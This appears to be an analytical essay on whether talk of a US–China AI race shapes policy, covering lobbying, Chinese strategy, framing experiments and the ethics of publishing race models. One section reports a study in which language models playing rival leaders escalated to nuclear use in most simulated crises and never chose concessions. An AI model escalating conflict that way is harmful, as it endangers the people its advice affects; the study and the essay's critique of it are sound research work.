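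It is unclear whether the argument about China persuaded policymakers. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that those who favour regulation change their position when he brings up China. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who edits Transformer, infers that the argument works, since experienced lobbyists keep using it. But Andreessen may overrate his own persuasiveness, and lobbyists' repeated use of an argument is weak evidence that it works. Governor Gavin Newsom did veto SB 1047, but his stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, not by how risky their uses were.

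By 2025 members of both parties in Congress were calling AI a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz as saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell as saying "we want to win against China". Cruz warned against heavy regulation, while Democrats argued that good rules could help American companies.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, with the words "Winning the Race" above its title. It opens by declaring that the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI. According to Asia Times, it lists more than 90 federal actions, many of which AI companies had asked for, such as fewer regulations and faster approval of data centres. OpenAI had mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the plan and had used rivalry with China to support all its proposals,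 including looser copyright rules for training data.

OpenAI had access, and its comments came before the plan. But Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and did so on his first day in office. He would probably have deregulated AI even without OpenAI's comments, although the companies may have influenced the details.

The idea of a race has also been used to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials wanted to win by keeping advanced chips from China. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", and thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. We can therefore predict very little about an official's chip policy from their belief in a race. We can better predict what they will reject, such as a rule that seems to slow American companies down.

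### Did officials use formal race models?

None of the statements quoted above from the two commissions and the White House refers to a formal race model. Transformer's history doesn't mention one either, although it names dozens of companies, donors, officials and writers. The first two notes in the Action Plan cite an executive order and Vance's speech in Paris. But missing citations are weak evidence that the models had no influence, because officials rarely cite mathematics even when they have learned from it.

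Matheny's career seems a more promising link between *Racing to the Precipice* and the chip controls, but it doesn't show that the paper influenced them. He had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong and Bostrom later worked on the paper. But he had left for an American intelligence research agency by 2009, and the paper came out in 2013. He could easily have read it afterwards, but the controls can be explained without it. In the paper's model, a bigger lead allows the leader to be more careful, but governments wanted bigger leads over their rivals long before anyone modelled them.

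Essays and lobbying are better explanations because both reached officials. The essays gave officials an account of what winning would mean, while lobbyists linked the race to particular bills. The two are hard to separate when the same people do both. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang's company, Scale AI, had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Less than two months after the advertisement, he co-authored the proposal for MAIM, which warns that a bid to win would invite sabotage.

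### How developers reasoned about the race

The founders of OpenAI were worried about Google, not China. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made this and other emails public. In one from 2017, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind.

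Altman's reasoning matches the stag hunt calculation when the chance that others will show restraint is close to zero. If others will certainly build AGI, your own restraint achieves nothing. But this belief also helped to create a new laboratory, which added another competitor to the race.

The case that a formal model had influence is also strongest among developers. Bostrom summarised the 2013 race model in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Musk and Altman both publicly recommended before they founded OpenAI. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned of a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first.

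This fits the model's result that a race is usually safer with fewer and friendlier teams. So the model passes the tests of access and timing, and partly passes that of specific content. Bostrom's book also argues for collaboration in ordinary prose, which could have had the same effect. If the model did influence the Charter, it pushed OpenAI towards cooperation, at least in its stated policy. But OpenAI kept the right to judge when a rival was close enough and careful enough, so the promise constrained it very little.

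OpenAI invoked China when it wanted money from the government. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", which shows that officials don't automatically believe a developer who describes a race.

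Dario Amodei reasons differently about China. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed an "entente" in which democracies would scale up AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to chips, then offer a share of the benefits to countries that cooperated. He credited the idea to a RAND draft. This credit is unusually good evidence that a strategist's idea reached a developer, though Amodei might well have favoured chip controls anyway.

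In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy and made any pause depend on having a significant lead over its competitors. A company in second place would thus have no obligation to pause, however dangerous its models were. The 2013 model would predict this when teams know each other's capabilities, since the leader can be careful only as far as its lead allows. But commercial pressure explains the change at least as well, because any company can see that it might lose customers by stopping alone. Anthropic did delay a training run that November, at a time when its critics were complaining that it was ahead.

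### Is China racing?

Many sceptics hold that the race began as an American invention. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the story of a US–China race for dominance began as "a fiction", and that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that American actors built and promoted the narrative almost entirely on their own. These sources are not fully independent, because Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote the passage quoted in the first paper and co-wrote the research on which Transformer based its history.

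The evidence they point to is fairly good, however. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and is mainly about using AI in ordinary industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that many countries can have at once.

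Chinese spending also gives little sign of a race to build AGI. Zhipu AI, one of the companies that say they want to build it, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government has made no concerted attempt to gather the country's computing power in one place, as it would need to do to build AGI by American methods.

People who think the rivalry is real have some evidence for it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a broad national effort in China, with state-backed industrial policy, leading technology companies and a large scientific workforce. In 2025 the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of support for the AI industry, and Chinese authorities told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have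 said they want to build AGI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Low spending on computing power is also an ambiguous sign, because the United States has for years made it harder for China to buy chips. A government that wanted to race but couldn't get the chips would look much like one that preferred to put AI in factories. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own. A government urgently trying to reach AGI in the next year or two would probably have bought every chip available. China seems to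 be preparing for a long competition in which it doesn't depend on American suppliers.

The rivalry between the United States and China is real, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese government is rushing to build AGI. A secret programme wouldn't appear in a Five-Year Plan, though its data centres would be hard to hide. American companies would be racing each other even if China had no AI industry.

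### Effects in China

If American talk of a race is becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy, Chinese policy should be getting more competitive in response. The best-known evidence comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America. She was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released the Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant pointed out that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

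This is a single secondhand remark from someone who wanted guardrails and may have wanted American visitors to feel responsible. But it is plausible that Chinese officials who expect the United States to race have less reason to accept limits, just as Vance did when he thought about China. However, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI at the same conference, so supporters of cooperation had not lost the argument.

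The chip controls' effect on China is much easier to trace than the rhetoric's. China is building its own chip industry partly because it can't rely on American supplies, and it would have had that reason even if no one in Beijing had read an American essay. If the essays and the race narrative made the controls stricter, they influenced China indirectly, but the controls' earlier history leaves it uncertain whether they made them stricter.

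### The dialogue of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

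Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which incidents to share. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In the same speech, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

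Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. The two presidents still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

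These meetings are evidence against the strongest claims that the race narrative prevents cooperation, since the two governments are discussing accidents, testing and weapons. But they have avoided discussing how fast to develop AI, the subject on which the narrative should matter most. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

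## Experiments on how competitive descriptions change behaviour

In a laboratory, researchers can offer two groups the same choice, describe it in competitive terms to only one of them, and see whether that group competes more. These experiments isolate the effect of the description. Historians can't do the same, because they can't find out what American officials would have done if nobody had called AI a race. However, most participants in the experiments are students playing for small sums.

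### The Wall Street Game

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published the most famous of these experiments in 2004. Pairs of people played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. The researchers told some pairs that it was the Wall Street Game and others that it was the Community Game. Everything else was the same. The cooperation rate was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game, according to the review of such studies in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023).

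Liberman and colleagues ran the experiment with American students and with Israeli pilots. The game's name affected the players' choices far more than people had predicted, and the players' reputations didn't indicate who would cooperate.

The study behind the 34.6-point figure had only 48 participants. If 24 of them played under each name, the margin of error on a single choice would be nearly 30 percentage points either way, so larger studies are a better guide to the size of the effect. The review gives figures for four two-player experiments that compared a community name with a financial one.

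| Year | Financial name | Participants | Rounds | Extra cooperation under the community name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2004** | Wall Street | 48 | 7 | +34.6 points |
| **2012** | Stock Market | 448 | 1 | +18.5 points |
| **2015** | Banker | 52 | 1 | −8.9 points |
| **2020** | Stock Exchange | 204 | 1 | +10.7 points |

Weighted by the number of participants, the average is roughly 15 points, though most of the participants come from the 2012 experiment.

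The effect is less reliable in larger groups. Five experiments used a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put in a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each person gains by keeping their own money. None of the five found a statistically significant difference. However, three compared a named game with an unnamed one, which is a weaker contrast than community against Wall Street.

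The researchers who did the review also ran a public goods game with 188 people in Zurich, calling it either the Community Game or the Wall Street Game. People played in groups of four, and each started with 20 points. When they played once, the name made no significant difference, with average contributions of 11.2 points in the Community Game and 11.5 in the Wall Street Game. They then played ten more rounds with new partners each time, and saw the results after every round. Contributions over these ten rounds averaged 11.2 points in the Community Game but 7.4 in the Wall Street Game, where they fell from 10.5 in the first round to 4.6 in the last.

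If this result holds up, it is more worrying than the original one, because a name that changes very little at first could matter a lot once people start reacting to one another. But the evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. People kept swapping partners within their session, so a few selfish players could lower everyone's expectations. Each session therefore counts as one independent trial, and the researchers ran only two sessions under each name.

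### Expectations or preferences

Giving a game a competitive name might make people want to win, or it might make them expect the other player to compete. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) tried to separate these explanations. Participants cooperated more in the Community Game than in the Stock Market Game, but the difference vanished when only one of the two players controlled her own move, and also when the players moved one after the other. If the name had changed how much people wanted to cooperate, the difference should have appeared in those versions too. The results fit better with an effect on expectations, which matter much less when there is no choice to predict or when a player can see what the other has already done.

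*Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) used the dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other has no say. Changing the labels made no clear difference, which also suggests that labels affect behaviour by changing what people expect others to do.

But the effect can reverse. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more under the Wall Street name in a repeated game where some players moved before others. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected. So a name seems to matter because of what people infer from it about everyone else. We can't assume that the word "race" always makes people more competitive. An audience that associates arms races with disaster might take it as a sign that the other side wants a way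 out.

Expectations can matter in a prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting pays more money whatever the other player does, because some players prefer to do what their partner does. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, asked 41 students outside economics what they would do if they knew their partner's move. Twenty-seven said they would cooperate with a partner who cooperated, and five said they would cooperate with one who defected. At least 22 would therefore match their partner, which makes the game a stag hunt for them. If governments are like those 22 students, calling AI development a race could push them across the belief threshold.

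### Learning game theory

Readers of a race model get a description of a situation and advice on what a rational player would do in it. Economics students hear a lot of that kind of advice. Frank and colleagues ran 267 prisoner's dilemmas for real money, in which economics majors defected 60.4 per cent of the time and other students 38.8 per cent. Men defected more often than women, and economics students were more likely to be men, but a gap of about 17 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, year of study and the version of the game.

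The gap between economics majors and other students almost disappeared when players could promise each other to cooperate, even though nobody could enforce a promise or find out who had broken one. Economics majors then defected 28.6 per cent of the time and other students 25.9 per cent, compared with 71.8 and 47.3 per cent when the rules didn't allow promises. This offers some hope that rivals can avoid a race by talking, though these players had just spent time getting to know each other.

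Competitive people may be more likely to choose economics, so these results don't show that economics made the students less cooperative. Frank and colleagues had two pieces of evidence that training played a part. Students of other subjects defected less in their later years at university, but economics majors did not. Over one term, students in an introductory course taught by a game theorist also became more cynical about whether they or other people would return lost money, while students whose teacher specialised in the economic development of Maoist China did not. Both comparisons are weak because students chose their own subjects and teachers.

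Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, argued that researchers should watch what economics students do rather than what they say or how they play games. They left envelopes of money in classrooms and found that people posted a larger share back to their owners from economics classes than from other classes. Two later studies of charitable giving found that economics majors already differed from other students when they began, with no sign that their training changed them, though one study did find an effect on students from other subjects who took economics courses.

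Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018), in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, avoided self-selection by assigning lessons at random. At Santa Clara University in California, 276 students played several games, read a short lesson on a screen, and played again. One lesson explained that economists assume people are self-interested, and showed how to find the move with the highest payoff. Another reported how people had played in experiments. A third, for comparison, explained how economists write games down.

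One of the games was the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $20, and if the other player rejects the offer, both get nothing.

| Lesson | Defection in the prisoner's dilemma | Average offer in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-interest** | 59% before, 82% after | $8.76 before, $4.70 after |
| **How people really play** | 57% before, 73% after | $8.09 before, $7.83 after |
| **Comparison** | 63% before, 74% after | $8.37 before, $7.76 after |

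Defection rose by 12 percentage points more after the self-interest lesson than after the comparison lesson, a difference just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.055). The evidence for a fall in offers was much stronger.

This experiment is about as close as a laboratory gets to Barnesian performativity. The researchers chose at random who would learn the theory, measured behaviour before and after, and found that people who had learned it behaved more as it predicts. The theory implies that the other player will accept even a very low offer, but most of the other players had read a different lesson, and the share of offers they accepted fell from 82 to 66 per cent. On average, the students who had learned the theory earned about as much from their offers as the comparison group, while the people receiving the offers earned roughly half as much.

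Some students may have taken the self-interest lesson as a hint about what the experimenters wanted, since it was headed as a guide to playing the games. But the lesson on how people really play was also headed that way, and it changed almost nothing. Students could also have copied the best moves, which the self-interest lesson worked through for two of the games. Yet they became less generous in the dictator game, which the lesson didn't cover. Their average gift fell from $4.89 to $3.10, while the comparison group's fell from $5.07 to $4.72. The session took about an hour, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted.

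### Ministers and chief executives

The psychologist Scott Plous used surveys of politicians to argue that the nuclear arms race was a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side preferred mutual restraint but thought the other preferred an advantage. Each government is then in a stag hunt but believes its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race.

Politicians have an obvious reason to tell a researcher that they prefer peace to superiority. The Pentagon wanted an advantage in 1971, when it demanded four missile defence sites for each Soviet one. Plous's surveys are therefore better evidence of what politicians believed about the other side than of what their own governments would have done.

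A label probably matters less to a minister than to a student in an experiment. Two strangers in a laboratory know almost nothing about each other, so even the name of the game is a useful clue to how the other will play. A minister has intelligence reports, advisers and years of dealings with the rival, and hears many competing descriptions of the situation. But nobody has dealt with a rival that has superintelligence, so ministers have less experience to draw on and the word "race" may influence them more.

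Expertise doesn't seem to give much protection. Ifcher and Zarghamee's lesson on self-interest changed students who had already studied economics or game theory at least as much as those who hadn't. The heads of AI companies may have a different advantage, since many of them know one another and can make promises in public. This makes their situation a little more like the version of Frank and colleagues' game in which promises nearly closed the gap.

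In a direct test for AI, researchers would give officials the same facts about a rival's programme, with and without the word "race". They would then ask the officials what they expected the rival to do, as well as which policy they preferred. Without the question about the rival, researchers couldn't tell whether the word had changed the officials' expectations or their aims.

### AI systems in simulated nuclear crises

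Language models learn from text that includes a lot of writing about strategy, and defence ministries are exploring whether AI could advise them in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. All three companies have since released stronger models.

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more aggressive option generally gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won.

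In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76 per cent reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference to GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne scored the options on a scale that went up to 1,000, for all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest score in each game was 175 without a deadline, equivalent to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 with one. Models reached 1,000 three times, all in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a random "accident" built into the simulation raised a lower choice to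 the maximum.

However, Payne's scenarios with deadlines were often more desperate in other ways too. In one, he told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, he warned them that defeat would destroy the regime, so "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. To do that, he would have to run the same crisis with and without a deadline.

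The rules also encouraged escalation. A model that made concessions would usually lose territory, and the side with more territory won, however many people had died. No humans played the same games, so we don't know whether people would have been more careful. But Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The way the researchers framed the scenario also strongly affected the models' behaviour.

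The models often wrote like Cold War strategists, discussing credibility and escalation ladders. Gemini explained the advantages of seeming unpredictable, much as Schelling had. Payne thinks the models' strategic abilities probably come from training on human writing, including the literature on strategy. He suggests that they may have used tactical nuclear weapons so readily because much of the Cold War literature treats these weapons as usable. He also suggests that the models may lack human fear, or may have calculated that nuclear weapons would help them win. His experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

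The instructions contained a lot of Cold War strategy. Payne adapted the options from Kahn's escalation ladder and based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. He gave the countries the doctrines of flexible response and massive retaliation, and the prompts mentioned "escalation control". A model that writes about ladders may only be repeating its instructions. Gemini's remarks about unpredictability may also repeat the briefing, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

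Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same briefings, so the briefings can't have determined what they did. That is a fair point, but the models could have behaved differently and still shared an influence, just as three generals who had all read Schelling could disagree about when to use nuclear weapons.

The models very probably had access to the strategists' work, but the prompts undermine any test of whether its specific content influenced them. To see how models behave without that work, researchers need one that wasn't trained on it. They could train two copies of a small model, one of them without writing about nuclear strategy in its training text, and have both play a crisis with no Cold War language in the briefing. If the copy trained on the strategists' writing used nuclear weapons much more often, that would be good evidence that the writing was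 partly responsible.

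## Should AI race models be published?

If calling a situation a contest can make people compete, then publishing a model of an AI race may help to cause one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of talking about a race separately from the risks of having one, such as neglect of safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also asked what researchers should do about these risks, and how else people might describe the rush to build powerful AI. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced plans to lead.

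Ó hÉigeartaigh later became more critical in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), and Transformer quotes him as calling the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that might fulfil itself. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson suggest that the race metaphor may be a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. Each country sees the other's investment as aggressive and invests more in response, and each round seems to confirm that the race was real from the start.

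These critics are mostly concerned with speeches and government plans, not equations. Six claims must be true for their worry to imply that researchers should stop publishing race models or publish them differently.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| **Decision-makers meet the models, directly or in summary** | Their briefings, reading and staff show no trace of the models |
| **The models change their beliefs about rivals or payoffs** | Officials who read a race model give the same estimates as officials who don't |
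| **The new beliefs change their decisions** | Officials revise their estimates but choose the same budgets and rules |
| **The decisions make rivals race** | Rivals had the same plans beforehand, or don't react |
| **The harm exceeds the benefit** | The models lead to caution or agreements more often than to racing |
| **Authors can do something about it** | Withholding or rewriting a model makes no difference to what readers do |

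A model can't cause a race unless the first four claims are all true. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 13 per cent, which isn't very reassuring when the race could end in catastrophe. But anyone who defends publication for its benefits also has to assume that the model will reach people and change what they do, because a paper that nobody reads can't prevent a race.

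### From a paper to a rival's decision

Officials rarely encounter a race model in its mathematical form. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen notes that a prediction based on a model often spreads rather than the model itself, and that the prediction's influence depends on its reach, whether people accept it, and whether it matters to them. A race paper can be influential even with a tiny readership, because very few people decide how fast the leading companies and governments move.

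There is little sign that formal race models have reached governments, though there is somewhat better evidence that one reached OpenAI's founders through Bostrom's book. Prose accounts of AI races get much further. For example, the Austrian Institute for International Affairs produced Späth (2026), *The Great AI Game*, in cooperation with the Ministry of Defence. Späth argues that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, but that other countries can get good enough AI without building the most advanced models themselves, which is a reason for Austria not to race. So even when a ministry reads about a race, we can't assume it will want to join.

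We don't know whether reading a race model changes an official's beliefs. The laboratory experiments with competitive labels suggest that descriptions can change what people expect of each other, and Brazilian officials shown a study's result moved their beliefs about a third of the way towards it. But neither the participants nor the officials were reading about a rival superpower.

The models could also change beliefs about payoffs. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race even when going fast isn't in their interest. If chess champions play furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, they are making a mistake, and their playing doesn't turn the event into a chess tournament. She thinks people overlook this when they see AI companies racing and conclude that the incentives must favour it. They then use the race to justify imposing large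 risks on others, and give up on coordination because they assume they can't influence rivals.

Grace instead pictures several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

Suppose that a city gains 10 if it pulls in a horse that holds treasure and loses 100 if the horse holds soldiers. If no other city has a horse, it should pull its own in only if the chance of soldiers is below about 9 per cent. Now suppose that a neighbour is certain to get treasure from its horse, and that the city will then lose 50 if it leaves its own outside. The limit rises to about 55 per cent. If the neighbour's horse is instead as likely to hold soldiers as the city's, and those soldiers would attack only the neighbour, the limit falls to about 38 per cent.

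A story in which the rival is certain to succeed can therefore make a very reckless gamble look sensible. This supports Grace's point that the incentives need checking, but it also shows why fear of a rival can justify taking some risk.

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has publicly weighed the same two dangers. According to Arbel and Tokson, he ordered the armed forces to build AI into a variety of systems and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment here means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.) His statement is good evidence of how officials explain their decisions but weaker evidence of why they make them, since a defence secretary who had always wanted faster procurement would say much the same. Arbel and Tokson allow for something similar among companies, for which they say the race may be only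 "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. That excuse can still do harm if it persuades Congress not to regulate the companies.

The evidence that rivals respond is better, but they seem to respond more to actions than to words. Arbel and Tokson's most striking example is OpenAI's release of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach could succeed. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek didn't need an essay or a formal model to know what to build. A published race model would have to work more indirectly, by changing what one side builds, buys or bans, which the other side would then have to react to.

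Arbel and Tokson also hope that policymakers who drop the race metaphor will see their other options again. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the spiral sustains itself once it has started. If it has started, a change of vocabulary won't remove the data centres and chip controls that each side now sees. In the stag hunt, too, stopping a race took a much larger change in beliefs than starting one. Authors who worried in 2013 about starting a race had a better reason not to publish than authors do now.

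### What publication might be good for

Much of the AI race would exist even if academics published nothing about it, because companies want revenue and governments want powerful weapons. Both also have plenty of money to promote their views, and would keep doing so if academics stopped writing about the race. Transformer reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. The fund supports candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI.

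If researchers stopped publishing models of AI races, bad arguments for racing would still circulate, and fewer people would answer them. Even showing that the race has no finish line requires analysing what the winner would get, which is already a strategic model. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the US government for treating AI as a contest with a single victor. Arbel and Tokson argue that leads don't last, because rivals copy so quickly. They cite Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and trained their own models on the answers. A government that expected its lead to last months instead of decades would have less reason to race against a restrained rival.

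They may be wrong about this. They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. An AI that improved itself might also widen its lead faster than anyone could copy it. They doubt that self-improvement would give exponential returns, but by September 2026 Amodei was citing AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason to slow down. Officials need to hear both sides of this dispute, and they can't if only one side publishes.

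One reply to the comparison with lobbyists is that a scholar may have much less money but much more authority. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, discusses a similar worry about climate change, which the philosopher Matthew Kopec raised in 2017. Economists and climate scientists often describe the problem as a tragedy of the commons, in which each country gains by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave this description its "high confidence", which made it harder to dismiss than if a lobbyist had said it. Kopec feared that governments would conclude that cutting emissions was irrational, and so make the description true.

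Some pessimistic models do good by prompting people to prevent the outcomes they project. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) examines the Covid-19 model that Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. One graph showed how far demand for intensive care beds would exceed supply, even with the milder measures then in favour. The British government changed its strategy that day and adopted almost all of the researchers' recommendations within days. If these measures saved lives, the epidemic departed from the model's worst scenarios partly because people had seen those projections.

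Some people took the success as proof that the researchers had exaggerated, because fewer people died than in the worst scenarios. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that this may have made the government more reluctant to order another short lockdown that autumn, when its scientific advisers wanted one.

An AI race differs from an epidemic because a rival government, unlike a virus, may change its plans when it learns that people are frightened. In the stag hunt example, a gloomy report cut each side's confidence in the other from 75 to 60 per cent and set off a race. If the report had also convinced both sides that a race by either would endanger everyone, and they counted that danger as a loss of 1 point, every payoff except the one for mutual restraint would fall by 1. At 60 per cent confidence, restraint would then be worth 2.0 and racing 1.6, so both sides would hold back. But if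 the report had cut their confidence to 40 per cent, restraint would be worth 1.0 and racing 1.4, and they would race despite the warning.

An author who wants to warn about a race should therefore avoid exaggerating how determined the rival is. A frightening article usually combines warnings about the danger, which encourage restraint, with warnings about the rival, which encourage racing.

The history of arms control is another reason to publish. The reasoning that made surprise attack look tempting also helped people argue for protecting missiles on both sides, and probably made the ABM Treaty stricter. Analysts of an AI race are looking for comparable measures. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contributors argue that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and propose new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" to separate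 military from civilian uses. Fudenberg and Koh had to model racing to find out when pacing would hold. A general rule against publishing race models would suppress this work too.

### Should a model's effects count in judging it?

van Basshuysen and colleagues think we may praise a model afterwards for its good effects. They compare it to a doctor who tells a patient that his smoking and drinking will probably give him a heart attack. If he changes his habits and stays well, nobody calls her a bad doctor. But they don't want scientists to build or choose models for the effects they hope to have, and conclude that "there should be no wishful modelling". People who found out would stop trusting the models, with good reason.

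The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard object even to the first part. Ortmann reports that they say changing the world is never a legitimate purpose for a model. In their view, scientists should state what would happen under each policy and leave the choice to everyone else. Most race models already take this form, since they show what rivals would do given certain payoffs.

Ortmann doubts that this is enough. The doctor's patient can decide for himself whether to stop smoking, but no single depositor can decide whether there will be a bank run. Suppose an economist correctly says that a run will start if 10 per cent of customers withdraw their money. If she keeps saying it on television, people may become so nervous that 5 per cent is enough, which would make her statement false. An AI race looks much more like the bank run than the patient's decision, because what each government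 should do depends on what it expects others to do.

Ortmann also thinks it is unreasonable to ask scientists to ignore effects they can foresee. In the climate case, he and Walter Veit argued that if a tragic model and a cooperative model are equally self-fulfilling, researchers should choose the cooperative one.

For AI, this advice works only if the rivals are in something like a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative model wouldn't come true, and a government that trusted it would lose. Nobody knows which game the United States and China are in, and each may face a different one. A researcher who chose the cooperative model for its effects would be risking other people's security without telling them.

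Donal Khosrowi, one of van Basshuysen's co-authors on the pandemic paper, offers a more practical test. A modeller's choices should stay the same if she changes her mind about which outcome is desirable. Would Roussel and colleagues still have put the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent if they had favoured a race? The same question applies to an analyst at a defence contractor who assumes a risk of 1 per cent.

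Ortmann replies that putting accuracy ahead of consequences is itself a value judgement. That is true, but putting accuracy first lets critics check the work. They can dispute whether 15 per cent is plausible much more easily than they can find out what an author secretly hoped readers would do.

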